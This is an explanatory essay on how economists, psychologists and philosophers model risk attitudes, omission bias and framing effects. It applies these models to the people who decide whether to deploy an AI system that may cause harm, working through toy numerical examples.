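# Measuring the risk attitudes of people who decide whether to deploy AI systems that may cause harm

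## What is a risk attitude, and where does it enter a decision to deploy an AI system?

A risk attitude is the weight a person gives to the spread of possible outcomes when choosing under uncertainty, beyond how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied risk attitudes with gambles for money, but the concept also applies to people who decide whether to release an AI system that will probably do some good and might do serious harm, much of it to people outside the company. Two such people can read the same test results and agree on how bad the harm would be, but disagree about whether to release the system because one gives more weight to the worst case.

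*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives an everyday example. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think the chance of getting a table is about 50%. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books a table at the mediocre restaurant. Their values and beliefs match, so the difference must lie in their attitudes to risk. Nate's choice has the better average outcome, since a 50% chance of something worth more than twice as much beats the sure thing on average. Kate is risk-averse, meaning she accepts a worse average outcome in exchange for less risk. A risk-neutral person ranks options only by their average outcome, and a risk-seeking person accepts a worse average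 outcome for a chance at the best result.

### A release as a choice between gambles

A developer (a person or company that builds an AI system and has a say in deploying it) can usually choose between deploying now, delaying while testing continues, and deploying with limits. The limits might restrict the system to a few vetted customers or switch off some capabilities. Decision theorists would call each option a gamble, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Delay is also a gamble, because users go without the benefits and a competitor may release something worse in the meantime.

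Take a toy case. Deploying has a 99% chance of an outcome worth +10 and a 1% chance of one worth −500. Withholding is worth 0. The units measure how good or bad each outcome is, all told, on the developer's own scale. The average is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 9.9 − 5 = +4.9

so a risk-neutral developer deploys.

That answer depends on three inputs. The first is the probabilities, which rest on evidence and can be improved by better testing. The second is the values, +10 and −500, which express a judgment about how much this kind of harm matters relative to the benefits. Testing can't settle that judgment. The third is an attitude to risk, which the developer adopted implicitly by treating the average as the answer.

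Delaying a release is not in itself a sign of risk aversion. Suppose a month of testing would reveal for certain whether the harm would happen. The developer could then release only in the safe case, which is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 on average, against 4.9 for releasing now. A risk-neutral developer should therefore wait if waiting reduces this value by less than 5. Real tests are never that accurate, but a less accurate test can still justify a delay without any risk aversion.

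### Expected utility and curvature

The standard theory of rational choice is expected utility theory. A person assigns each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, points out that expected utility theory posits only two internal attitudes, credences (how strongly a person believes things) and utilities (how strongly she desires or values outcomes). The theory has no separate attitude to risk, so anyone using it to describe a cautious person has to represent the caution in her utilities.

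The usual way is to bend the utility function. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the function is concave, and its owner prefers a sure $100 to any gamble that averages $100. A straight line gives risk neutrality and a convex curve gives risk seeking. Economists often use a one-parameter family with constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), with u(x) = ln x when γ = 1

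The parameter γ (gamma) sets how sharply the utility function curves. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For a coin flip between $50 and $150, it is $100 (the average) at γ = 0, about $87 at γ = 1, and $75 at γ = 2. Estimates of γ for ordinary income tend to be a little above 1, although researchers disagree about how to measure curvature.

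This formula applies to total holdings, which have to stay positive, so it is awkward to use for deployment decisions. If the toy case is measured in millions of dollars and γ = 1, a company worth $1,000 million should deploy, but a company worth $600 million should withhold, because the bad outcome would leave it with only $100 million. This makes sense for a firm protecting its balance sheet. When the loss is injury to strangers, it is much less clear what "total holdings" would mean, or why the thousandth injury should count for more than the first, as a concave curve implies.

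Expected utility theory also faces more general complaints. Lara Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) compares two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but hates to risk ending up with none. Both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between zero and two, so expected utility theory has to describe them with the same concave utility curve, although only one of them values the second cup less than the first.

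Curvature that fits a person's choices about small bets can also imply implausible choices about large ones. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that an expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that risk-averse. So a researcher who measured a developer's curvature with small bets and extrapolated to a catastrophe could get absurd results.

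The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.11·u($1m) to be larger than 0.10·u($5m) and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility curve can produce both. People reject the first gamble because it carries a 1% chance of nothing when they could have been certain of a million, and a release decision can easily depend on a chance of about that size.

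### Weighting the worst case directly

Buchak's own alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, gives the attitude to risk a function of its own. List the outcomes from worst to best. Start from the utility of the worst, which the person is sure to get at least, then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

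The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², improvements that arrive only in some cases count for less than their probability, and the person is risk-averse. A concave r makes her risk-seeking. Clatterbuck and colleagues work through a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. Its plain average is +50. With r(p) = p² the value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so she refuses the bet. (One sentence in their appendix has the direction backwards: it is exponents above 1 that make a person more cautious.)

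Squaring can also reproduce the choices Allais described. If $5 million has 2.5 times the utility of $1 million, a person with r(p) = p² chooses the sure $1 million in one pair of options and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other.

Now apply the same function to the release. The worst outcome is −500, and there is a 99% chance of doing 510 better than that:

−500 + 0.99² × 510 = −500 + 499.85 ≈ −0.15

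This developer withholds the system only because her r differs from the risk-neutral developer's. They agree that the chance of harm is 1% and that the harm is worth −500.

The gap can be expressed as a difference in acceptable risk, the highest probability of the stated harm at which a person would still deploy given the stated benefits. Acceptable risk is 10/510, or about 1.96%, for the risk-neutral developer and about 0.99% for the developer who squares. At these low probabilities, squaring has roughly the same effect as doubling the chance of harm. The 1% risk at which she withholds is barely above the risk she would accept, so she would have deployed if her r had been slightly closer to risk-neutral.

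Limits on the release can matter more to the risk-averse developer than to her risk-neutral colleague. Suppose a restricted version offers only +4 but has a 0.2% chance of a smaller harm, worth −50. Its expected value is about +3.9, so the risk-neutral developer still prefers the full release at +4.9. The risk-averse developer values the restricted version at about +3.8 and the full release at slightly below zero. Someone who asked her only whether she would deploy the full version would record a refusal and miss that she would release the restricted one.

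Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to weigh risk in this way. Some defenders of expected utility argue that its axioms are correct, and that people who violate them will make inconsistent plans over time or turn down free information. Turning down information would be a problem for a model of careful developers, who are supposed to want more tests. Other defenders keep the theory by redescribing the outcomes, so that "nothing" becomes "nothing, plus regret at having passed up a sure million". The dispute matters less for measurement. Clatterbuck and colleagues review laboratory and field evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations, and a study of developers has to be able to record risk aversion whether or not it is rational.

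### Reference points, losses and small probabilities

The theories so far treat an outcome as a total. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, started instead from how people choose in experiments. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value function, which assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss, as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. This difference in steepness is called loss aversion. A common rule of thumb is that a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain, but researchers dispute how general the effect is, especially at small stakes.

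The convex part means that people will often gamble to escape a loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment by Williams whose subjects were risk-seeking when they faced a certain loss. They were indifferent between a sure loss of 100 and an 80% chance of losing 200, which is an average loss of 160. The same subjects were risk-averse about a favourable bet, since they were indifferent between not betting and taking a gamble worth 30 on average, with a 35% chance of losing 100.

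A shift in the reference point can therefore reverse a choice while every fact stays the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect when only the description has changed. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, subjects chose between two programmes to fight an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When descriptions of the same programmes gave the number of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

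The decision in the toy release can flip in the same way. Suppose a developer is risk-neutral except that she counts losses double. If she compares outcomes with a world without the product, deploying is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so she withholds. Then the company announces a launch date, and she starts to think of the product as already out, although the model, the users and the danger are the same. Withholding is now a loss of 10, which she counts as −20. Deploying offers a 99% chance of no change and a 1% chance of losing 510, which she counts as −10.2, so she deploys.

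Decisions also depend on how people weight probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found in the 1979 work that people generally give outcomes less weight than their probabilities, but tend to give too much weight to outcomes with low probabilities. If the same developer gave the 1% chance a weight of 3%, deploying would count as about −31 even after the announcement, and she would withhold again. She can sincerely believe the chance is 1% and still act as though it were higher. Severe harms from AI tend to have small and disputed probabilities, so probability weighting matters a good deal for any survey that shows people percentages.

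### Unknown probabilities

All of this assumes that the developer has a single probability, but often she has a range. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. It is distinct from risk aversion, which can apply even when every probability is known.

The classic demonstration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. When a correct bet on the color of a drawn ball wins $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. In both cases, they probably chose the bet because they knew its odds.

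The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to model this. One is to keep a set of probabilities and rank options by their lowest expected utility across the set. A less pessimistic version averages that lowest value with the expected utility under the person's best estimate of the probabilities, giving the best estimate more weight the more confident she is in it.

Suppose the best estimate of the probability of harm in the toy case is still 1%, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.2% to 2.5%. At 2.5%, deploying is worth 10 − 0.025 × 510 = −2.75, so a developer who considers only the worst figure does not deploy. A developer who uses the averaging rule deploys if her confidence in the best estimate is above about 36%.

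The two developers respond differently to new evidence. If further testing confirms that the chance is 1%, the ambiguity-averse developer no longer has a reason to hold back, so she releases the system. The developer with r(p) = p² still withholds it, because she had assumed 1% all along. A company that mistook the second developer for the first would spend money on tests that could not change her mind.

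### Why a decision does not reveal an attitude

An observer who sees only that a developer withheld the product learns very little about her attitude to risk. A risk-neutral developer who puts the chance of harm at 2% calculates an expected value of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 500 = −0.2 and withholds it. A risk-neutral developer who accepts the 1% but thinks the harm is twice as bad also withholds it.

| Developer | Chance of harm | Value of harm | Value of deploying | Choice |
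|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1% | −500 | +4.9 | Deploy |
| Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | 1% | −500 | −0.15 | Withhold |
| Risk-neutral, more pessimistic | 2% | −500 | −0.2 | Withhold |
| Risk-neutral, rates the harm as worse | 1% | −1,000 | −0.1 | Withhold |
| Counts losses double | 1% | −500 | −0.1 | Withhold |
| Ambiguity-averse, looks at the worst case | 0.2% to 2.5% | −500 | −2.75 | Withhold |

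The overlap is greater than the table suggests. A developer who squares the probability of the better outcome and believes harm has a 1% chance gives the bad outcome a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. She values this release the same as a risk-neutral developer who believes the chance is 1.99%. Changing the stakes will not distinguish the two as long as harm remains the worse outcome. A bet that paid out if the harm occurred would distinguish them, because a prize of 100 would be worth about 2 to the risk-neutral developer and 0.01 to the risk-averse one. Asking each of them for the probability would also work, provided they answer honestly, and would avoid a bet on harm.

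In principle, enough choices can separate a person's beliefs, risk attitude and utilities. If their preferences over a rich set of gambles satisfy Buchak's axioms, those preferences determine a single probability function, a single risk function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. One company's release history contains far too few choices for this. Commentators who call a laboratory reckless for releasing a model, or timid for holding one back, may therefore be describing its beliefs about the danger rather than its risk attitude. The distinction matters because better evidence can correct a mistaken belief but doesn't change a risk attitude.

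### Developers and evaluators

In practice, different people supply the different inputs. Inside an AI company, technical and safety staff test the model and report the results. Senior executives usually decide whether to release it, and a board or internal safety committee sometimes reviews the decision. Some companies have also committed in advance to thresholds that limit the choice. Evaluators, inside or outside the company, judge whether a system is safe enough to deploy. Outside evaluators include METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They generally inform the decision but don't make it.

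Evaluators are supposed to provide the probabilities, and executives the values and the attitude to risk. But when an evaluator gives a verdict such as "safe enough", it already includes a view about how much risk is worth taking, and the executive who reads it may not know whose view that is.

Caution can also enter the decision twice. Suppose an evaluator believes the chance of harm is 1% but reports 2% to be on the safe side, and the report goes to an executive with r(p) = p². She values the release at −500 + 0.98² × 510, or about −10.2. With the evaluator's actual estimate of 1%, she would have valued it at about −0.15, so the extra caution turns a marginal refusal into a firm one, which neither of them intended. An evaluator who is keen on the product may make the opposite error and report too low a probability. Researchers therefore need to ask evaluators for their probabilities separately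 from their verdicts, and to find out what executives believe about the danger before calling them cautious or bold.

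## Do people judge causing harm as worse than allowing it?

The developers in the toy release valued the harm at −500 without considering how it would come about, but this matters to most people. A company causes deaths if it releases a medical chatbot that gives fatal advice, but only allows them if it withholds the chatbot and people die for lack of advice. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Psychologists call acts "commissions" and failures to act "omissions", and omission bias is their term for the tendency to judge harm from an act more harshly than equal or greater harm from a failure to act. Calling this tendency a bias implies that it is a mistake, which many philosophers dispute.

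Judging caused harm as worse than allowed harm can easily change a release decision. In the toy example, a developer who gives double weight to harm she causes will count −500 as −1,000, and that alone makes her withhold the release.

### The founding experiments

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still make the vaccine compulsory. Anyone who just wanted fewer deaths should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000. Of the students, 9% went that high, 57% gave a figure between 1 and 8, and 23% would not accept any deaths from the vaccine.

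When the students heard that the vaccine could kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% now accepted the maximum, although the net number of lives saved at each level was the same as before. Their earlier reluctance came from the idea of killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

In a second experiment, 24 students gave usable answers about vaccinating a child of their own. On average, they accepted about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 from the vaccine's side effects, but 7.1 from flu that the vaccine failed to prevent. They gave much the same answers about a law requiring vaccination.

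This experiment also tested the effect of missing information. Some versions mentioned that 100 in 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects and that no available test could identify them. The overall death rate stayed the same, but the average vaccine death rate the students would accept fell to about 4.4, and to 3.2 when the description named a body chemical as the cause. Mentioning a group susceptible to the flu made no significant difference. So the students counted missing information against vaccinating, but not against leaving the child unvaccinated. An evaluator who remarks that nobody can tell which users are vulnerable might similarly make people less willing to release an AI system, even if her estimate of the harm already includes those users.

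In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked students to judge the morality of acts and omissions that led to the same outcome. In one story, John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another the opponent orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Of 57 students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and one student rated it as more immoral. The result was similar (68%) for a witness who either lies to the police about a car accident or keeps quiet while they blame the wrong driver.

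The effect was much weaker when participants made the decision themselves. Spranca and colleagues asked 48 people to rate two options for a patient whose infection had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. Treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Most participants rated treatment far above doing nothing. Participants preferred doing nothing, the riskier option, in 13% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, making treatment riskier, participants preferred treatment in only 2% of comparisons.

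Participants made these ratings as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official, and their bias towards inaction did not differ significantly between the roles. But Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people showed a bias towards action when judging a decision maker in a position of responsibility, so it is hard to predict from these experiments whether an AI executive would lean towards action or inaction.

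### Permission to stand by

Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, used the standard trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless John throws a switch that sends it down a track where it will kill one. Each study split 100 American online participants between two questions. In the first study, 70% of one group thought it was acceptable for John to throw the switch, but only 36% of the other group thought he was required to, so most people would permit him to stand by while five people died. A later study reversed the numbers, so that throwing the switch would kill five people instead of one. There, 82% called throwing it unacceptable, although it leads to the same number of deaths as standing by in the first study.

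A general dislike of interfering cannot explain this. When the side track was empty, 92% said John had to throw the switch. When there was one person on each track, only 22% to 28% thought it acceptable to switch, but 60% accepted diverting the trolley from one painting to another. People mainly objected to acts that put somebody new in the trolley's path. If people judged AI releases the same way, they would consider a harmless release that saves lives obligatory, and a release that kills a few people to save many optional. Researchers would miss this difference if they asked only whether a release is "acceptable".

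People also tend to reject harmful omissions. For *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote 60 dilemmas in which someone sacrifices one life to save others. In one, a doctor saves five patients by cutting off another patient's blood transfusion, or by giving up that patient's treatment. In a pilot, 44 students agreed with the sacrifice 13% of the time when it required an act and 27% of the time when it required an omission.

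Baron and Goodwin (2020) observe in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that in most dilemmas of this kind, the better outcome requires an act. Someone who refuses may be obeying a rule against killing or may just be reluctant to act. Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, separated these explanations by adding a friend who is about to throw the switch, so that the participant can only let him do it or stop him. In their second study, 100 participants chose between a relative and a larger group, and they favoured the group more often when that meant not interfering. An evaluator who can object to a release that executives have already approved is in much the same position as these participants.

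### How solid is the effect?

The vaccine result has drawn the most criticism, partly because of how Ritov and Baron asked the question. In their last experiment, 40 students filled in a blank with the number of flu deaths per 100,000 above which they would vaccinate their child. The average answer was 2,584 when the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, and 10,693 when it killed 1,000. The often-repeated claim that people want the disease to be at least ten times as deadly as the vaccine comes from these figures.

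However, a single extreme answer can greatly change the average of open-ended answers. Suppose 39 students had written 10, the answer that minimises deaths, and one had written 100,000, meaning never. The average would have been about 2,510, which is close to the published figure. The real answers were probably more varied, but we can't tell from the average how many students were reluctant.

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that fill-in-the-blank questions confuse people and produce extreme answers. In their own data, most participants were willing to vaccinate, and the choice depended on which outcome they expected to regret. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, defended the effect but stressed how much people differ. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since Ritov and Baron had written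 in 1990 that most of their subjects showed no bias, but that a substantial minority could still affect policy. At an AI company, one biased person can affect deployment if that person signs off releases.

Later research has supported the findings on moral judgment better than the vaccine numbers. Spranca and colleagues showed people the contrasting endings side by side, which might have prompted them to find a difference. A pre-registered replication of one of their experiments, with 313 participants, gave different versions to separate groups, and those who read about harm through action still gave harsher ratings.

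People judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, according to *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021), which combined 49 effects from 21 samples. It estimated the difference at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act would be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of a harmful omission about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. Some of the paper's tests suggested publication bias, so the true difference may be smaller.

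The evidence is weakest for real behaviour. In *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, Gärtner and Sandberg (2017) gave 400 people in Copenhagen a choice between a selfish split of money (90 kroner for themselves and 10 for a stranger) and a fair one (70 each). For some, a pre-ticked box marked the selfish split as the default. Of those who had to press a button to confirm this default, 44% took it, compared with 47% of those who could let a timer run out. The experiment had 14 such choices with different sums. The researchers pooled 13 of them, counting only cases in which the selfish split was the default, and estimated that being able to stay passive changed the share who took it by 0.4 percentage points.

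Their second experiment, with 453 online workers, presented the selfish split as the payment participants were already due. This raised selfish choices from 34% to 58%. Letting people keep the money by doing nothing did not raise the share further (56%). The experiment involved small sums of money rather than injuries, but an apparent preference for harmful omissions may sometimes be a preference for the option presented as the default.

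### Why would people make the distinction?

Many people think that an omission is not really a cause. Of the 26 participants who judged John's silence more leniently and answered clearly about causation, 22 said that he did more to cause the illness by recommending the dressing than by staying silent, and that this justified their ratings. In a later experiment by Spranca and colleagues, about half the participants thought harm was less immoral if it would have happened even without the person there. A developer who withholds a useful system can tell herself that the deaths it could have prevented would have happened even if her company had never existed. A developer can make the same excuse for releasing a dangerous system just before a rival would have.

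Intention explains part of the effect, since people who do harm by acting usually mean to. To remove that difference, Spranca and colleagues rewrote the story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent orders it. Nearly everyone now judged his intentions to be the same in both endings. Of those 33 people, 10 (30%) still thought recommending the dressing was worse, and none thought staying silent was. That share is much smaller than the original 65%, but the researchers had also changed the questions.

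People may also treat inaction as the reference point, so that harm from an act feels like a loss and harm from an omission like a missed gain. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that subjects always judged acts more harshly than omissions when both led to the worse outcome, but that the gap shrank or reversed when both led to the better one. Regret follows a similar pattern. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) asked subjects about managers who could change a production process. Subjects preferred the change when the manager did not know how things would turn out, but judged it worse than inaction when he learned that the option he gave up would have done even better. A developer who expects an investigation after any accident may therefore be more cautious than one who expects never to find out.

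People may also avoid causing harm because others punish it more than allowing harm. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, set up a game in which one participant could take money from another by acting or by failing to act. Participants chose the omission more often when a third party could punish them. This might explain why Gärtner and Sandberg found no effect, since their participants were anonymous and nobody could punish them. An anonymous survey could therefore understate how strongly an executive avoids causing harm when journalists and courts could scrutinize the decision.

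### Is the asymmetry a mistake?

Ritov and Baron think it is a mistake to let more people die in order to avoid killing fewer. Suppose you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, and chance picks the victims from the same population in both cases. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. This is a strong argument, but it depends on the victims being chosen at random from the same population, so a company whose product helps its customers and kills people who never used it can't appeal to what everyone would have wanted.

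In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels tried to isolate the difference between killing and letting die with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, so this difference alone could not matter morally. Jonathan Bennett argued that the distinction is hard to define, and that the definitions that work pick out features of no moral interest, such as there being few ways to bring about a result and many ways not to prevent it.

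Philippa Foot used a different pair of cases. A rescuer driving to save five people may leave one person elsewhere to drown, but may not drive over one person trapped on the road to reach the five. One person dies and five are saved in both cases, and Foot concluded that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The Smith and Jones cases don't refute this, because both men intend to kill, and a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases can make a large difference in another.

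Warren Quinn explained the stricter duty not to harm by what it means for a person's life to be her own. If anyone could injure you whenever doing so helped enough other people, your body would be at the disposal of whoever needed it. Fiona Woollard developed this idea, arguing that people need both protection against harm that others impose on them and limits on what they must give up to help. On that view, a developer can withhold a system that would save more lives than it took without making a mistake about the numbers, because the people it would kill have a claim against the developer that the people it would save do not. That claim is weaker if the people at risk have agreed to the risk.

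Spranca and colleagues reply that such arguments rest on intuitions about cases, and that philosophers can have the same biases as everyone else. I give this reply less weight because their own side also relies on intuitions. Rachels's argument, for example, depends on one about Jones.

Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, apply omission bias to a new technology, drugs and devices that improve thinking. They argue that people are likely to overlook the harm of not introducing it. They also accept that a critic's bias doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

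### Putting a weight on harm caused

Suppose that releasing a medical system would certainly cause 10 deaths and prevent 100. Count each death the developer allows as 1 and each death she causes as w. Releasing costs 10w and withholding costs 100, so she refuses when

10w > 100, or w > 10

She refuses if she gives a death caused more than ten times the weight of a death allowed. The answers Ritov and Baron collected imply very different weights depending on the question.

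| Question about the vaccine | Average answer | Implied w | Release the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable vaccine deaths, if flu kills 10 in 10,000 | 5.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Flu deaths needed, if the vaccine kills 1,000 in 100,000 | 10,693 | 10.7 | No |
| Flu deaths needed, if the vaccine kills 100 in 100,000 | 4,316 | 43 | No |
| Flu deaths needed, if the vaccine kills 10 in 100,000 | 2,584 | 258 | No |

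A few extreme answers could have inflated the last three rows. It would be unwise to apply a weight from one questionnaire to a decision about releasing an AI system. No finite weight is high enough to represent the students who would accept no vaccine deaths at all.

The weight w can also be mistaken for risk aversion. In the toy release, a risk-neutral developer with w = 2 accepts a chance of harm of up to 10/1,010, or about 0.99%. The developer who squares her probabilities has the same limit. Asking both developers about certain deaths would help tell them apart, because attitudes to risk don't affect choices between certain outcomes.

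### Harm through someone else's choice

"Causing" is a poor description of some AI harms. If a system recommends the wrong dose and the patient dies, the developer's product did the damage. But if a criminal uses the system to shut down a hospital's computers and patients die, someone else's decision comes between the release and the deaths. Foot noticed that a person can allow harm by removing an obstacle holding it back, and she called this enabling. Christian Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Gerhard Øverland argued in 2014 that enabling harm is a third category beside doing and allowing. They found that ordinary people described some of the philosophers' standard cases as enabling, and treated enabling differently from doing and allowing when deciding who owed compensation.

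Switching off a safeguard fits Foot's description well, but supplying a capable tool fits it less well, because the developer adds a means of doing harm and may not remove any obstacle.

How a developer classifies deaths can determine whether she releases a system. Suppose 4 of the 10 deaths come from the system's own errors and 6 from misuse, and she gives a weight of 12 to each death she causes and 5 to each death she enables. The weighted total for releasing is 4 × 12 + 6 × 5 = 78, which is less than 100, so she releases. If she thinks of all 10 as deaths she caused, the total is 120 and she refuses. Respondents who are told only that "the system will cause 10 deaths" must each decide which kind of death is meant.

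### When delay is the action

So far, releasing the system has been the act and withholding it the omission. Now suppose that hospitals already use the system, and the developer is deciding whether to suspend it for more testing. The numbers are the same, but suspending it now looks like an act that causes 100 deaths, while leaving it running allows 10. With w = 12, the weighted harm is 1,200 for suspending it and 10 for leaving it running, so she leaves it running. Before the launch, she would have refused to release it, because the weighted harm was 120 for releasing it and 100 for withholding it.

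A company can produce some of this shift without any hospitals by announcing that the system will launch on Monday unless someone blocks it. If an executive must instead sign an order either to release the system or to delay it, both options look like acts. The weight w then multiplies both the harm from releasing (120) and the harm from delaying (1,200), so she releases the system whatever her value of w.

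Bennett would say that this relabelling shouldn't matter. Defenders of the distinction can agree, because they care about how the person is connected to the harm. Jeff McMahan has argued that someone who withdraws help that she herself is still providing may only be letting people die. By that standard, a developer who suspends her own service allows the 100 deaths, just as she would have before the launch. A government that orders her to suspend it is in a different position, because it stops someone else's help from reaching the patients.

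## Does it matter whether harm is certain or only probable?

Trolley cases specify exactly who will die, but a developer almost never knows this. Releasing a system exposes people to a chance of harm, which she may have to weigh against a loss that is certain if she holds the system back. The simplest approach is to multiply each harm by its probability, so a 1% chance of killing 100 people is as bad as killing one person for certain. People sometimes judge harms this way, but often do not.

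### A sure loss against a gamble

The earlier epidemic example, which psychologists call the disease problem, comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Of the students who read that the sure option would save 200 of the 600 people, 72% preferred it to the gamble. Only 22% preferred it in a separate group who read that 400 people would die under that option.

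A safety team could cause a shift like this by accident. Suppose a flaw in a medical AI system will kill 600 patients. The team can install a partial fix that saves 200, or try a new fix with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Executives will probably lean towards the partial fix if a memo describes the options by how many patients would be saved, and towards the new fix if it describes them by how many would die.

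Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this reversal, which Tversky and Kahneman also saw among university faculty and physicians. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked physicians, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of long-term survival but carried a 10% risk of death in the first month. When the figures described survival, 84% of the physicians chose surgery, compared with 50% when the figures described deaths. The study didn't compare a sure thing with a gamble, since neither treatment guaranteed survival, but the choice was much closer to one that physicians really make.

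The average framing effect is smaller than the original disease problem suggests. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which covered 136 papers and nearly 30,000 participants, put it at about 0.3 standard deviations. In 2014, the Many Labs project reported an effect of about 0.6 after repeating the disease problem in 36 samples. Either effect is still large enough to change a close vote on a release. If people would otherwise split evenly, an effect of 0.3 moves the share choosing the sure option from about 43% to 57%, and an effect of 0.6 from about 37% to 63%.

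David Mandel objected in 2014 that readers might not take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. If they read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, the sure option is better than the gamble, and if they read "400 people will die" as at least 400, it is worse. Both majorities would then have chosen the option that saved more people. In Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the text specified exact numbers, and most participants who read the standard wording took it to mean "at least". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect persisted despite such clarifications, so the dispute is still open. A survey of AI developers can avoid the problem by stating both figures, for example that exactly 200 people will live and exactly 400 will die.

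### The pull of certainty

The certainty effect is the finding that cutting the probability of an outcome by some proportion matters more to people if the outcome was certain to begin with. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which one participant in ten played for real money, 78% of participants preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. The researchers then divided both probabilities by four, and 58% of a second group preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory allows a person to choose either prize, but requires her to choose the same one both times.

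When lives are at stake, a sure loss looks especially bad. Most respondents thought that losing 75 lives for certain was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble kills 80 people on average. But when both probabilities were divided by ten, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100.

This happens even when a loss only sounds certain. In another version, lives were in danger only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a probability of 10%. If it did, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall probabilities were again 10% and 8%, but people chose as if the 75 deaths were certain. Tversky and Kahneman called this pseudocertainty. An AI risk assessment can easily present harm in the same way. An executive who reads that 75 people will die if attackers get past the safeguards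 may gamble to avoid that loss, even if the chance of a successful attack is only 10%.

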